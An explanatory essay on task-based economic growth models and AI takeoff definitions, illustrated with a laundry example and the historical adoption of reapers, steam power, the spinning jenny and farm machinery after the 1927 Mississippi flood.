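# Task automation and economic growth, from mechanization to AI takeoff

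## Tasks, automation and the meaning of takeoff

Tilling the soil is one of the oldest tasks in farming. People first did it with hand hoes. Later an ox or a horse pulled a plough, then a tractor did, and some tractors now steer themselves by satellite. The task is still to turn the ground before planting, but people do less of the work.

Economists have built growth models on this kind of observation. A task-based model treats production as a long list of tasks that either a worker or a machine could in principle perform. A task is automated when it passes from labour to capital, which is the economists' word for machines, buildings, software and, on the old farm, oxen. By this definition, the steam engine and a language model that writes computer code are part of the same process. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) model AI as the latest stage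 of this process, which is at least 200 years old. This lets them test ideas about AI against a long record. AI forecasters have since borrowed the models to ask how fast growth, or AI progress itself, would accelerate as AI takes over more of the work.

### Counting tasks

The tilling example comes from *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), which uses it to defend the simplifying assumption that the list of tasks never changes. In the model, the tractor is a new procedure for an old task, and a firm picks whichever procedure costs least.

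The example also shows a limit of the simplification. An ox pulls the plough, but someone still has to walk behind and guide it, and satellite guidance took over the steering only much later. Tilling was therefore automated in stages rather than on a single date. Tom Davidson, whose *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) brought these models into AI forecasting, handles this problem by dividing work into the smallest possible tasks, so that a machine either does a task or doesn't.

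The automated share, f, is the fraction of tasks that machines do. If machines do 60 out of 100 equally important tasks, f is 0.6. Tasks rarely matter equally, so the count needs weights. Davidson weights each task by the pay people earned for doing it in 2020, so an hour of surgery counts for more than an hour of filing. Work that machines had entirely taken over before 2020 earned no wages that year and gets no weight. Davidson's percentages therefore start near zero around 2020, while a count that included every task automated since the spinning wheel would already be high. Percentages from the two kinds of count can't be compared directly.

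The automation rate, x, is the fraction of the remaining manual tasks that machines take over each year, so a constant x raises f by less each year. If f is 0.6 and x is 5%, machines take over 5% of the remaining 40%, and f rises by two percentage points. When f is 0.9, the same x adds only half a point.

### Production, productivity and the capital share

A production function is a rule that links the quantities of inputs to the quantity of output. The simplest kind has two inputs, labour and capital, and economists usually assume that doubling both would double output.

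Output tends to grow faster than growth in inputs alone can explain, and the difference is called total factor productivity (TFP) growth. Suppose capital grows 3% in a year and hours of work grow 1%, while the owners of capital receive 35% of all income and workers receive 65%. Capital then accounts for 1.05 points of growth (35% of 3) and labour for 0.65, or 1.7 points together. If output grew 2.9%, the remaining 1.2 points are TFP growth, which is also the average Jones and Tonetti report for American private business from 1950 to 2023. Because TFP growth is calculated as a remainder, it includes the effects of better machines, better management and errors in the data.

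The 35% in this example is the capital share, the fraction of income that goes to the owners of machines, buildings and software. It is close to the American average for the period. The capital share is the weight in the sum because, in a competitive market, each unit of an input earns what the last unit adds to output. An economy in which machines did everything would have a capital share of 100%.

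### Left shoes and brands of coffee

The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the most important concept for the whole argument. It measures how easily more of one thing makes up for less of another. *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020) defines it through prices. If the relative price of a good falls by 1%, buyers raise the relative quantity they purchase by σ%. The paper's example of the lowest possible value, zero, is left and right shoes. However cheap left shoes become, nobody wants more of them than of right ones. At the other extreme, σ is infinite for two brands of coffee that nobody can tell apart, because buyers take whichever is cheaper.

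A workshop has 100 workers, half making left shoes and half making right shoes. Each worker makes ten shoes a day, so the workshop produces 500 pairs. The owner then buys a machine that makes left shoes at almost no cost and moves everyone to right shoes. Output doubles to 1,000 pairs a day, but a faster machine would not raise it further because the workers can make only 1,000 right shoes.

A coffee roastery with the same staff makes 500 bags of each of its two brands, 1,000 in all. Its owner buys a machine that roasts one of the brands. Total output can now grow as far as the machine's capacity allows, and the workers who roast the other brand soon produce only a small share of it.

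Task models treat workers and machines as substitutes within a single task, so the cheaper one gets the job. Different tasks are usually assumed to be closer to complements. Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3, and *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a newer paper by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), sets it at 0.5. Any value below 1 makes every task essential, just as no amount of tilling makes up for a harvest that nobody brings in. An essential task that improves slowly holds back total output and is called a bottleneck, or a "weak link" in Jones and Tonetti's work. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that published estimates of σ range from below 1 to above it, so the assumption that tasks are essential is open to dispute.

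When σ is below 1, a good's share of total spending falls as its relative supply grows. At a σ of 0.5, for example, a 1% rise in relative supply lowers the good's relative price by 2%. As food became abundant, people spent a smaller part of their income on it. The same can happen to whatever machines produce, which is one reason the capital share need not rise as machines do more.

### A short history of the models

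Joseph Zeira wrote the founding model in 1998. In its simplest form, automation raises both the capital share and the long-run growth rate, but in the United States both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. Much of the later work tries to reconcile the model with that stability. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2018) let researchers invent new tasks for people as well as automate old ones, so f can hold steady if the two keep pace. Aghion and colleagues (2017) instead made tasks essential, so that falling prices for automated goods offset their growing number, and they extended automation to research. Davidson (2023) combined the task model with a forecast of effective compute, meaning physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Jones and Tonetti (2026) used historical data to estimate how much past growth came from automation,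 then ran their model forward. Charles Jones co-wrote the 2017 paper, the 2026 paper and the scenarios with Korinek, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it looks.

### What "takeoff" means

The word "takeoff" comes from writing on AI risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for the time between human-level AI and AI far beyond human level. Ajeya Cotra, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, objects that both ends of that interval are hard to define. She prefers to look at AI's effects on the outside world, such as how many years' worth of progress in batteries or materials happen in one calendar year.

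Davidson starts the clock earlier. In the summary for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, takeoff begins when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and ends when it could do the same for every one of them. Each part of the definition carries some weight:

- A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does. A plumber's diagnosis of a leak counts.
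- "Readily" means that organisations could profitably rearrange their work around the AI within a year if they made it a priority.
- "Automate" requires enough computing power to run as many copies as it takes to replace everyone who does the task.

Davidson admits that the 20% threshold is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as self-driving cars might be enough to reach a 5% threshold, and by 50% the world might already look transformed. Davidson's median estimate for the whole interval is about three years.

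### Smooth is not the same as slow

Many people in the field would have called a three-year takeoff slow, because they used the word for any takeoff without a sudden jump. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even that would be fast by ordinary standards, since doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the recent pace.

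Smoothness and speed are separate properties. If the share of cognitive tasks that AI could do rose steadily from 20% to 100% in three years, it would grow by about 2.2 percentage points every month, which is fast but involves no jumps. A takeoff could also be slow and still have jumps, if it came from a few abrupt breakthroughs, each a decade apart. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, makes the same distinction and treats continuity as a question of how surprising progress is. Scott Alexander, in the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses the example of Mount Everest, whose face has no steps when viewed millimetre by millimetre but is still too steep for most people to want to ski down.

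A smooth takeoff may even be faster than a sharp one. Raemon argues this in the LessWrong post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*. In a smooth takeoff, middling AI systems already help build better ones, and the help compounds, whereas in a sharp takeoff AI contributes little to AI research until near the end. Raemon holds this conclusion only weakly, and it depends on how useful the middling systems are. The suggested terms, "smooth" and "sharp", are useful because they don't imply how long a takeoff will take.

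### Capabilities and output

A more serious ambiguity is whether "takeoff" refers to what AI systems can do or to what the economy produces. Two people who use the word differently can agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether takeoff is under way. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* separates "capabilities takeoff speed" from "impact takeoff speed" and measures the latter mainly by gross domestic product (GDP), for example as the time it takes annual GDP growth to rise from 5% to 20%.

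Takeoff in output can be slower or faster than takeoff in capabilities. Regulation or caution could keep very able systems out of most workplaces for decades, and output would then grow slowly long after capabilities had risen quickly. But suppose firms need ten years to adopt the first useful systems and only one year to adopt the last and best. If the last systems are invented twelve years after the first, their effects on the economy come only three years apart, and takeoff is faster in output than in capabilities.

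Physical limits widen the gap between what AI can do and its effect on GDP. In Davidson's model, unlimited cognitive labour combined with today's machines and technology would raise GDP only about fourfold, because thinking can't replace physical inputs such as the bricks in a house. GDP also lags behind capabilities, so dangerous capabilities could exist well before any economic sign of them. For these reasons Davidson focuses on capabilities but also reports GDP figures. Korinek and colleagues use separate inputs in their model for how many tasks AI can affect and how widely people use it.

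Takeoff had not visibly begun in output by mid-2026. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows twelve American indicators and compares each with its own past behaviour. Seven were neutral, including growth in output and in TFP. Three gave mild evidence of takeoff, and two gave strong evidence: the capital share and the share of software and research in business assets. Both of these had been trending upward since well before modern AI, so they are weak evidence of AI's effects in particular. The lab concluded that there was no decisive evidence of takeoff.

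Such a tracker is meant to detect explosive growth, meaning growth whose rate keeps rising. Trammell and Korinek distinguish a growth rate that rises without limit as time goes on from one that rises so fast that output becomes infinite at a finite date. Infinite output is physically impossible, so the useful question is whether growth could follow such a path until land or energy runs short.

### The puzzle of the steady 2%

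History gives reasons to doubt a takeoff in growth. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that American growth has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years. That made people about twenty times richer, but the rate hardly changed as electricity, the tractor and the computer arrived. A desktop computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s. Timothy Taylor, in the Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), asks what someone in 1970 would have predicted if told that computing was about to become 100 million times cheaper. Growth stayed near 2% for the next half-century, which would not have been the obvious prediction.

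Growth has changed pace before, though. According to Davidson's report, world output took 539 years to double in the period up to 1500, and 33 years in the period up to 1913. Some of that speed-up came from population growth, but the Industrial Revolution, which was an episode of automation, did raise the growth rate itself.

Machines have been taking over tasks for two centuries, while growth in rich countries has stayed near 2% a year. Economists and AI researchers disagree widely about how much AI will change that rate. Forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the coming decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026).

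## How the task model turns machines and workers into output

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of that disagreement to economists' view that slow tasks seriously limit growth. Economists build this view into their forecasts through a few equations that a growth economist would have recognised ten years ago. The version below follows Jones and Tonetti's March 2026 draft, with simpler notation.

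### From tasks to output

Output, Y, is a kind of average over all the tasks:

Y = Z × (average of Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Yᵢ is the quantity of task i that the economy completes, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Z is anything else that affects productivity, such as product quality or the allocation of resources between firms.

When σ is 0.5, the formula reduces to a harmonic mean. If four equally important tasks each run at 100 units, output is 100. Unlimited output of one task raises the total to only 133, but cutting one task to 10 units lowers the total to 31.

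Jones and Tonetti use infinitely many tasks, numbered along a line from 0 to 1, so that the automated share f can take any value in that range and change smoothly. Some tasks matter more than others, but they include each task's importance in the productivity of the worker or machine that does it. Their f therefore counts every task equally, unlike Davidson's share, which weights tasks by pay.

A second equation describes what happens inside a single task:

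Yᵢ = mᵢ × Kᵢ + hᵢ × Lᵢ

Kᵢ and Lᵢ are the capital and labour that firms assign to the task, mᵢ is what one unit of capital can do in it, and hᵢ is what one worker can do. Because the two terms are added, machines and workers are perfect substitutes within the task. If a machine washes four times as much as a person, it replaces four people, however many machines and workers the firm already has. *Automation* (Restrepo, 2023), a review of the field, defends this assumption with the example of a welding robot, which for practical purposes can fully replace a human at the narrow task of welding car parts.

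In the task model, a better computer raises m in the tasks that computers do and leaves h unchanged. Workers can still earn more as a result, because the tasks they do become scarce relative to everything else. Models that treat capital and labour as single aggregates leave it unclear whether a better computer counts as more machines or as more capable workers.

### When a firm automates

Firms pay a rental price, r, to use a unit of capital for a day, and a wage, w, for a day's work. One unit of task i costs r/mᵢ by machine and w/hᵢ by hand. The firm uses the machine when that costs no more, which is the same as saying:

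mᵢ/hᵢ ≥ r/w

Take a laundry that pays workers $100 a day and rents machines at $50 a day, so that r/w is 0.5.

| Task | Kg per worker per day | Kg per machine per day | Machine-to-worker ratio | Cheaper method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washing | 50 | 200 | 4.0 | Machine |
| Drying | 100 | 100 | 1.0 | Machine |
| Ironing | 40 | 16 | 0.4 | Worker |
| Folding | 80 | 8 | 0.1 | Worker |

Machines do two of the four tasks, so f is 0.5. The dryer is no faster than a person, but it does the drying because it rents for half the wage. Ironing costs $2.50 a kilogram by hand and about $3.13 by machine.

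Ironing is the next task to switch, and higher wages alone could cause it. At a wage of $125, ironing by hand costs $3.13, the same as by machine. At the old wage, the two costs also become equal if the machine improves to 20 kilograms a day or its rent falls to $40. Any of these changes brings f to 0.75. Folding is much further from switching. The folding machine would have to become five times faster at a wage of $100, or wages would have to reach $500 with the current machine.

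Cheap labour can therefore delay the adoption of a machine that already works. A general rise in worker productivity, however, need not slow automation. If everyone became 10% more productive at every task and wages rose 10% to match, no task would shift between workers and machines.

By the same rule, the laundry would go back to ironing by hand if wages fell again. Jones and Tonetti rule out such reversals, which seems reasonable for the periods of a decade or longer that they study. A more serious weakness is that the rule treats each task separately. *Chaining tasks, redefining work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows that when AI can run several consecutive steps as an unbroken chain, a firm may automate a step that, taken alone, a person would do better. *Workflows and Automation* describes the opposite case, in which workers keep doing some tasks that a machine could take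 over because the practice makes them better at related tasks that it can't.

### Thinner capital and concentrated labour

Although a single laundry can rent as many machines as it likes at the going price, a whole economy has only the capital it has already built. When machines take over a new task, some of that capital has to come from other tasks, and the workers who did the task move to tasks that people still do.

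The effect is easiest to see when workers are equally productive at everything and machines are equally productive at every task they can do. Each automated task then gets K/f of the capital, and each manual task gets L/(1−f) of the labour. Putting these amounts into the output equation leaves two totals:

Effective capital = m × K × (1/f)^(1/(1−σ))

Effective labour = h × L × (1/(1−f))^(1/(1−σ))

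The fraction 1−f enters the manual side twice, because only that fraction of tasks is manual and because workers are divided among those tasks. The exponent 1/(1−σ) combines both effects. When σ is 0.3, raising f from 0.5 to 0.6 cuts effective capital by 23% and raises effective labour by 38%.

The next table gives the multiplier on effective labour for several values of σ. If machine output were unlimited, total output would equal this multiplier times the output of an economy without machines.

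| Automated share f | Workers per remaining task, relative to f = 0 | Multiplier at σ = 0.2 | Multiplier at σ = 0.3 | Multiplier at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 16 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 18 | 27 | 100 |

When machines do half of the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many workers, which accounts for a factor of two in the multiplier. The rest comes from plentiful machine work making up a little for scarce manual work. If tasks were perfect complements, like left and right shoes (σ = 0), only the factor of two would remain.

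At high levels of automation the multiplier depends heavily on σ, and Jones and Tonetti have changed their value for it more than once, so any number from this model should be given with its date. Their January slides, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), used 0.5, and the March draft used 0.3. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports a value of 0.2 in July.

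A constant automation rate x adds x/(1−σ) to the annual growth rate of effective labour. With x at 2% and σ at 0.3, that is about 2.9 percentage points. The addition stays the same even though f rises by less each year, because each newly automated task frees workers for a shrinking set of remaining tasks. Thinning has the opposite effect on capital, which can explain how measured capital productivity in American private business could fall by about 1% a year after 1950 while machines got better.

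Real workers are not equally good at everything. A laundry that handles 400 kilograms a day needs ten people to iron and only five to fold, because people iron more slowly than they fold. A machine that takes over the ironing therefore frees two thirds of the staff, instead of the half it would free if people did both tasks equally fast. Jones and Tonetti assume that machines usually take over tasks like ironing, which use at least an average amount of labour. They base this on Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and the reverse. If they are right, the formula gives the minimum concentration.

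Capital also goes disproportionately to tasks that machines do badly, as long as tasks substitute poorly for one another. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) adds that machines improve with the data they collect in use. The tasks with the least data therefore attract extra capital, which helps machines at the edge of automation keep pace with the rest.

A single worker's time can also become concentrated in fewer tasks. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, by Joshua Gans in Agglomerations, gives the example of a radiologist who no longer has to do routine triage and can spend more time on difficult diagnoses. In the underlying model, from Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation*, the extra attention improves the quality of the remaining work, which makes it harder for a machine to compete at those tasks.

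All this assumes that displaced workers find other tasks, which in the basic model they do immediately and at no cost. Restrepo's version has several groups of workers with different skills, and a group that can't easily switch tasks may end up with lower real wages if the machines that replaced it saved little money.

### Why the switch itself adds nothing

Before the laundry automates ironing, handling 400 kilograms a day takes 15 workers and six machines and costs $1,800. Once an ironing machine can handle 20 kilograms a day, the owner rents 20 of them for $1,000 a day and lets ten workers go, which saves the same amount. On the day of the switch, total cost and productivity stay the same, but labour's share of the cost drops from 83% to 28%.

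Jones and Tonetti prove that this holds in general if productivities, wages and rental prices change smoothly. Each task then switches from labour to capital when the two methods cost the same. The effect on TFP is proportional to the difference between the task's cost with labour and its cost with capital, which is zero at that moment. The loss from spreading capital over more tasks exactly cancels the gain from concentrating labour on fewer.

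The benefit comes later. Suppose the ironing machine improves by 4% a year and human ironing by 0.5%, while wages and rents stay put. After ten years machine ironing costs $1.69 a kilogram, and ironing by hand would have cost $2.38. For the economy as a whole, the equation is:

TFP growth = growth of Z + growth of h + capital share × (growth of m − growth of h)

The terms for growth in m and h are cost-weighted averages over the tasks that machines and people do. Productivity grows at least as fast as people improve in all tasks, and faster in automated ones because machines improve faster than people. Automating more tasks extends this faster growth to more of the economy. Without new automation, the boost to overall growth would fade, because better machines make automated tasks cheaper, which shrinks the capital share when σ is below 1.

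How much growth comes from automation depends on how many years of improvement one counts after a task is automated. Jones and Tonetti compare this to asking how much growth comes from new companies. Apple and Google contributed very little in their first year, but a great deal if everything they did later counts as the result of their entry. The same ambiguity affects studies that compare a factory that bought robots with one that didn't, because the difference includes all the improvement since the purchase, plus any jump at the start.

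TFP jumps when a new machine is already much cheaper than the worker it replaces. In Restrepo's model of automation, no machine can do the task until an invention makes one available at well below the cost of labour. The immediate gain in TFP is roughly the labour share of income, times the fraction of labour's work that switches to machines, times the proportional saving on that work. If labour receives 65% of income, 2% of its work switches and the machines are 30% cheaper, TFP rises by about 0.4%. If the machines are 5% cheaper, it rises by less than 0.1%.

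Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call machines that barely save anything "so-so" technologies. In an MIT Sloan article, Acemoglu gives the example of Tesla's attempt to fully automate its California assembly plant. The attempt caused delays and malfunctions, and Elon Musk later admitted it was a mistake.

Jones and Tonetti's formula for equally productive workers also describes an economy with jumps. It assumes that machines are already cheaper than workers at every task machines can do, so only invention limits f, and each newly automated task brings an immediate gain. Much of AI may fit this case better than the smooth one. Many office tasks are not yet automated because language models can't do them reliably, and once a model can, running it may cost far less than a salary. A law that delays adoption would also lead to a jump, because the potential saving grows while the law is in force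 and is realized all at once when the law changes.

### Tasks that people and machines do together

Coey suggests several ways to update the model for AI. One concerns the plus sign, which treats machines as replacements for workers within a task. Many people instead use AI as a partner, possibly in the same tasks that hold back output. In the standard model, better machines can't raise worker productivity, h, so manual tasks improve only as fast as people do. If machines also raised h, the slowest tasks would speed up without being automated.

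The size of the change depends on how people and machines combine. Suppose that in some joint task a 1% better machine adds 0.3% to output and a 1% better worker adds 0.7%. If machines improve by 4% a year and workers by 0.5%, output from the same staff and equipment grows by 1.55% a year, about three times the rate for unaided workers. The automated share f doesn't change, so tracking only f would miss the improvement. But if the task needs workers and machines in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, better machines soon stop helping, and the workers' slower improvement limits output.

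One reply is to split the task more finely. Jones and Tonetti break partly automated tasks into subtasks when they measure f. Jones similarly explains the continued demand for radiologists by noting that software reads scans, but the job includes other tasks that software doesn't do. Splitting works well when the subtasks are separate, but less well when a tool makes a person more productive at a task that remains entirely human, as when a negotiator rehearses with a language model and then negotiates better without it.

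Restrepo suggests other ways to relax the assumption. A machine may need workers of a different kind, as when women and children tended the spinning and weaving machines that replaced skilled artisans. Customers may also prefer to deal with a human, which makes the human and machine versions of a service different products.

Some newer models treat helping workers as a separate process from automating their tasks. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*, study AI tools that leave every task with people. Bottlenecks still occur, because total productivity is especially sensitive to tasks with few workers. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) has separate terms for the share of tasks automated and for how much technology helps people with the rest, so either can change without the other.

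That model also includes "artificial labour", which does tasks as a worker would but which firms can build and own like any other capital. Coey similarly proposes a stock of digital workers with its own term in the task equation and its own investment. The adoption rule would hardly change, since a firm would choose the cheapest of three methods. Supply would change much more, because the human workforce grows slowly whatever firms do, whereas firms could add digital workers as fast as they were willing to invest.

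## Factor prices and the timing of adoption, from steam power to AI

Unlike the laundry in the last section, which could rent one machine for one day, a farmer in 1850 who wanted a mechanical reaper usually had to buy it. The reaper cost the same whether it cut five acres of wheat or fifty. Economists call this a fixed cost, because it doesn't depend on how much work the machine does. Fixed costs are one reason a machine can exist for decades before it is worth buying. Another is factor prices, which are the prices of labour, capital and fuel.

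### The reaper and the size of farms

Obed Hussey sold his first reaper in 1833, and Cyrus McCormick demonstrated a rival the next year, but farmers didn't buy reapers in large numbers until the mid-1850s. Olmstead (1975), in *The Mechanization of Reaping and Mowing in American Agriculture, 1833–1870*, asks why this took almost twenty years. The economic historian Paul David had offered an answer in 1966: most farms were too small. David compared the yearly cost of owning a reaper with the wages it saved on each acre:

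Break-even acreage = yearly cost of the reaper / (days of labour saved per acre × daily wage)

Around 1850, a reaper cost the equivalent of 97.6 days' wages for a hired labourer. David assumed that it lasted ten years, so it lost a tenth of its price each year. Interest at 6%, charged on half the price because the machine's value shrank over time, added another 3%. The yearly cost was therefore 13% of the price, or 12.7 days' wages. Since the reaper saved 0.273 days of labour per acre, it saved money only on farms with more than about 46 acres of grain. By the mid-1850s the price had fallen to 73.8 days' wages, which lowered the threshold to 35 acres.

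*Pre-Frontier Reaper Adoption in the Shenandoah*, a study of early buyers in and around Virginia, found that the average farm was below the threshold in both periods, but that the gap narrowed from 21 acres to 5. Farms vary in size, so the smaller gap put many more of them above the threshold. Labour became more expensive relative to reapers because railway builders in the fast-growing Midwest were competing with farmers for workers, according to an article from the Richmond Fed.

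Olmstead agreed that farm sizes and wages mattered but objected that farmers shared reapers. In a sample of McCormick's sales from the 1850s, a quarter of the purchases listed two owners. Other farmers hired a reaper by the acre. Two neighbours with 25 acres each could have passed David's threshold in 1850 by buying a reaper together. In *Beyond the Threshold*, Olmstead and Rhode (1995) later found a surprisingly large number of small farmers among the early buyers.

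If farmers could share reapers, the size of a single farm can't explain most of the delay. David also left out the considerable improvement in reapers between the 1830s and the 1850s, and took each farm's acreage as given, although a farmer who owned a reaper had a reason to plant more wheat. His formula doesn't include the price of wheat, yet McCormick's sales in Pennsylvania, Maryland and Virginia rose from 74 in 1850 to 466 in 1854, when the Crimean War had made wheat expensive. A reaper that cost more than 200 bushels of wheat in 1851 cost about 80 three years later. David's arithmetic is still the right test for a given machine, as long as the acreage includes everything the machine cuts.

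### Steam against water

Steam took much longer to spread. Thomas Newcomen built a working engine in 1712, and James Watt patented a much better one in 1769. But as late as 1830, British industry got no more power from steam than from water, according to *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003).

| Year | Steam horsepower in Britain | Water horsepower in Britain | Yearly cost of one steam horsepower |
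|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | £33.5 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | £20.4 |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 | £20.4 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | £8.0 |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | £4.0 (1910) |

The costs are for a textile mill in a district with cheap coal, except those for 1760, which are for a typical mine engine. They include interest, wear, labour and fuel.

Early steam engines burned a lot of coal. A Newcomen engine used about 30 pounds an hour for each horsepower it produced. Watt's engine used 12.5 pounds, the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century used 5, and the best engines of the early twentieth century used 2. A mill that needed 20 horsepower for a 12-hour day would have burned 7,200 pounds of coal with a Newcomen engine, 3,000 with Watt's and 1,200 with a high-pressure one. A water wheel needed no coal, so a mill with a good stream had little reason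 to switch to steam.

Local coal prices determined who switched to high-pressure steam engines first. Arthur Woolf pioneered these engines in the tin mines of Cornwall, where coal was so expensive that saving it was worth the trouble. In the Lancashire textile mills, where coal was cheap, they became economical only after a better boiler was invented in the early 1840s. The historian Nick von Tunzelmann found that the money cost of steam power in Manchester hardly fell between 1800 and the late 1830s.

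Water power was also improving as steam spread. British mills more than tripled their use of it between 1760 and 1870, and in the United States its cost fell during the nineteenth century, though more slowly than the cost of steam. Steam became cheaper than water for American manufacturers in most places only in the 1850s, and it overtook water there in the 1860s. Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of Britain's steam power, and farms used almost none.

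This slow spread limited steam's contribution to growth. Crafts estimates that steam added 0.01 percentage points a year to the growth of British output per worker between 1760 and 1800, and 0.02 points over the next thirty years. The contribution peaked at 0.38 points between 1850 and 1870, about 80 years after Watt's patent, and railways accounted for two thirds of it. Computers and telecommunications added 0.68 points a year in the United States between 1974 and 1990. The estimates for steam leave out indirect benefits, such as those from moving factories into cities. Crafts thinks these were probably larger after 1850 than before, so including them would make the delay look even longer.

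### Did high wages make the spinning jenny pay?

The economic historian Robert Allen argues that the Industrial Revolution began in Britain because of factor prices. British wages were high and British coal was cheap, so machines that replaced labour with capital and energy became profitable there first. Coal matters for the steam engine, but Allen's best-known test case is the spinning jenny, which was turned by hand.

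James Hargreaves developed the spinning jenny in Lancashire in the 1760s. It let one woman spin cotton on many spindles at once, while a spinning wheel had only one. A jenny with 24 spindles cost about 70 shillings, and a wheel cost a shilling or less. Allen (2007), in *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, calculated whether a woman who spun at home would have recovered that cost. In his central case, she spins for the equivalent of 100 full days a year and the jenny triples her speed, so she can make the same yarn in 33 days.

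| | England (pence) | France (sous) |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a jenny | 840 | 2,800 |
| Daily wage | 6.25 | 9 |
| Price in days' wages | 134 | 311 |
| Value of 67 days saved each year | 417 | 600 |
| Yearly maintenance | 84 | 280 |
| Net saving each year | 333 | 320 |
| Yearly return over ten years | 38% | 2.5% |

Other investments at the time paid about 15%, so the jenny was a good purchase in England but a poor one in France. Allen estimates a return of −5.2% for India, but this is more speculative because nobody has found Indian prices for a jenny. Adoption fits these estimates. Britain reportedly had 20,070 jennies in 1788, while France had about 900 in 1790, almost all in factories with state support. French spinners could have adopted the machine, since their government had obtained one from Lancashire in 1771 and promoted it. Allen makes a similar argument about invention, that nobody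 had a reason to spend years developing a machine that would lose money in their own country.

Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese (2011), in *The Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution*, pointed out that Allen's calculation has the spinner buy an expensive machine and then leave it idle for most of the time she used to work. If she kept working 100 days and sold three times as much yarn, the return would be about 139% in England and 54% in France. The jenny would then have been profitable in both countries, so wages could not explain why the French ignored it.

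Allen (2011), *The Spinning Jenny*, replied that profits would still be much higher in England. Allen later accepted that constant working time was more realistic, but argued that the jenny is still unprofitable in France once the calculation includes the other steps in making yarn. In Allen (2018), *Spinning their Wheels*, a pound of cotton yarn took about 2.07 days to make by hand, but only one of those days was spinning. Most of the rest was carding (combing the fibres straight). A jenny that tripled the speed of spinning would cut the total to 1.4 days, so a woman who did every step herself would make about 50% more yarn, rather than three times as much. With the prices in the table and 100 days of work across all the steps, the jenny returns roughly 22% in England and makes a loss in France. Allen's conclusion holds despite this objection if the spinner also does the carding, but not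 if someone else can supply her with enough carded cotton.

A second dispute is about the wages themselves. Humphries and Schneider (2019), in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, collected more than 2,500 records of spinners' earnings. Allen had assumed that a woman working full time could spin a pound a day, but most of the women in the records spun less than half of that. They earned barely enough to live on, and their wages did not rise sharply before the jenny appeared. Allen answered that most of these women worked part time, and that many of the productivity figures came from spinning schools and poor relief, where slow workers were common. Low pay for women would also have made a machine that saved their labour less attractive.

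Humphries and Schneider, in *Losing the Thread*, responded with 1,726 further observations and a better measure, the price per pound. Merchants paid by the pound, so their potential savings depended on that price, however long the spinner took. A woman who spun half a pound a day for fourpence cost as much per pound as one who spun a whole pound for eightpence, so low daily earnings don't rule out expensive yarn. But Humphries and Schneider found no rise in the price per pound around 1760, which is strong evidence against the idea that rising labour costs set off the spinning inventions. It is weaker evidence against Allen's comparison between countries. To test that comparison, historians would need records of what French merchants paid their spinners.

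### What happens when workers leave

England and France differed in many ways besides wages, so comparing them can't settle whether scarce labour speeds up mechanization. Two sudden losses of farm workers in the United States give better evidence.

In 1927 the Mississippi broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. Landowners there depended on poorly paid Black workers and sharecroppers, and used the law and the threat of violence to keep them from leaving. After the flood, the Red Cross put its refugee camps under local control, which in practice meant that powerful white planters ran them, and many camps forced Black refugees to work. Large numbers of Black families left for Chicago and other northern cities. By November, between two thirds and four fifths of families had left some parts of the lower Mississippi Delta, and sellers of farm machinery were busy.

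Hornbeck and Naidu (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, used census data from 1900 to 1970 to compare counties flooded in 1927 with others in the same state that had been similar before the flood. The Black population of the flooded counties fell at once and did not recover, and farms there came to use substantially more capital than farms in the comparison counties. Counties near other large southern rivers, which had no such flood, showed little relative change. Hornbeck and Naidu also consider whether the flood encouraged mechanization directly, by destroying old equipment or changing the soil, and find that this explanation fits the evidence less well.

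Southern farmers could have bought machinery for planting and cultivating cotton well before the 1930s, and replacing mules with tractors for this work was associated with a 30% cut in labour. But they had little reason to switch while they still needed many hands to pick the crop. Planters often hired workers for the whole year to be sure of having them at harvest, so a tractor in spring saved work they had already paid for. Even after the flood, mechanization did not raise the value of farmland in the flooded counties relative to the others. Landowners there had adapted to losing cheap labour but would have preferred to keep it.

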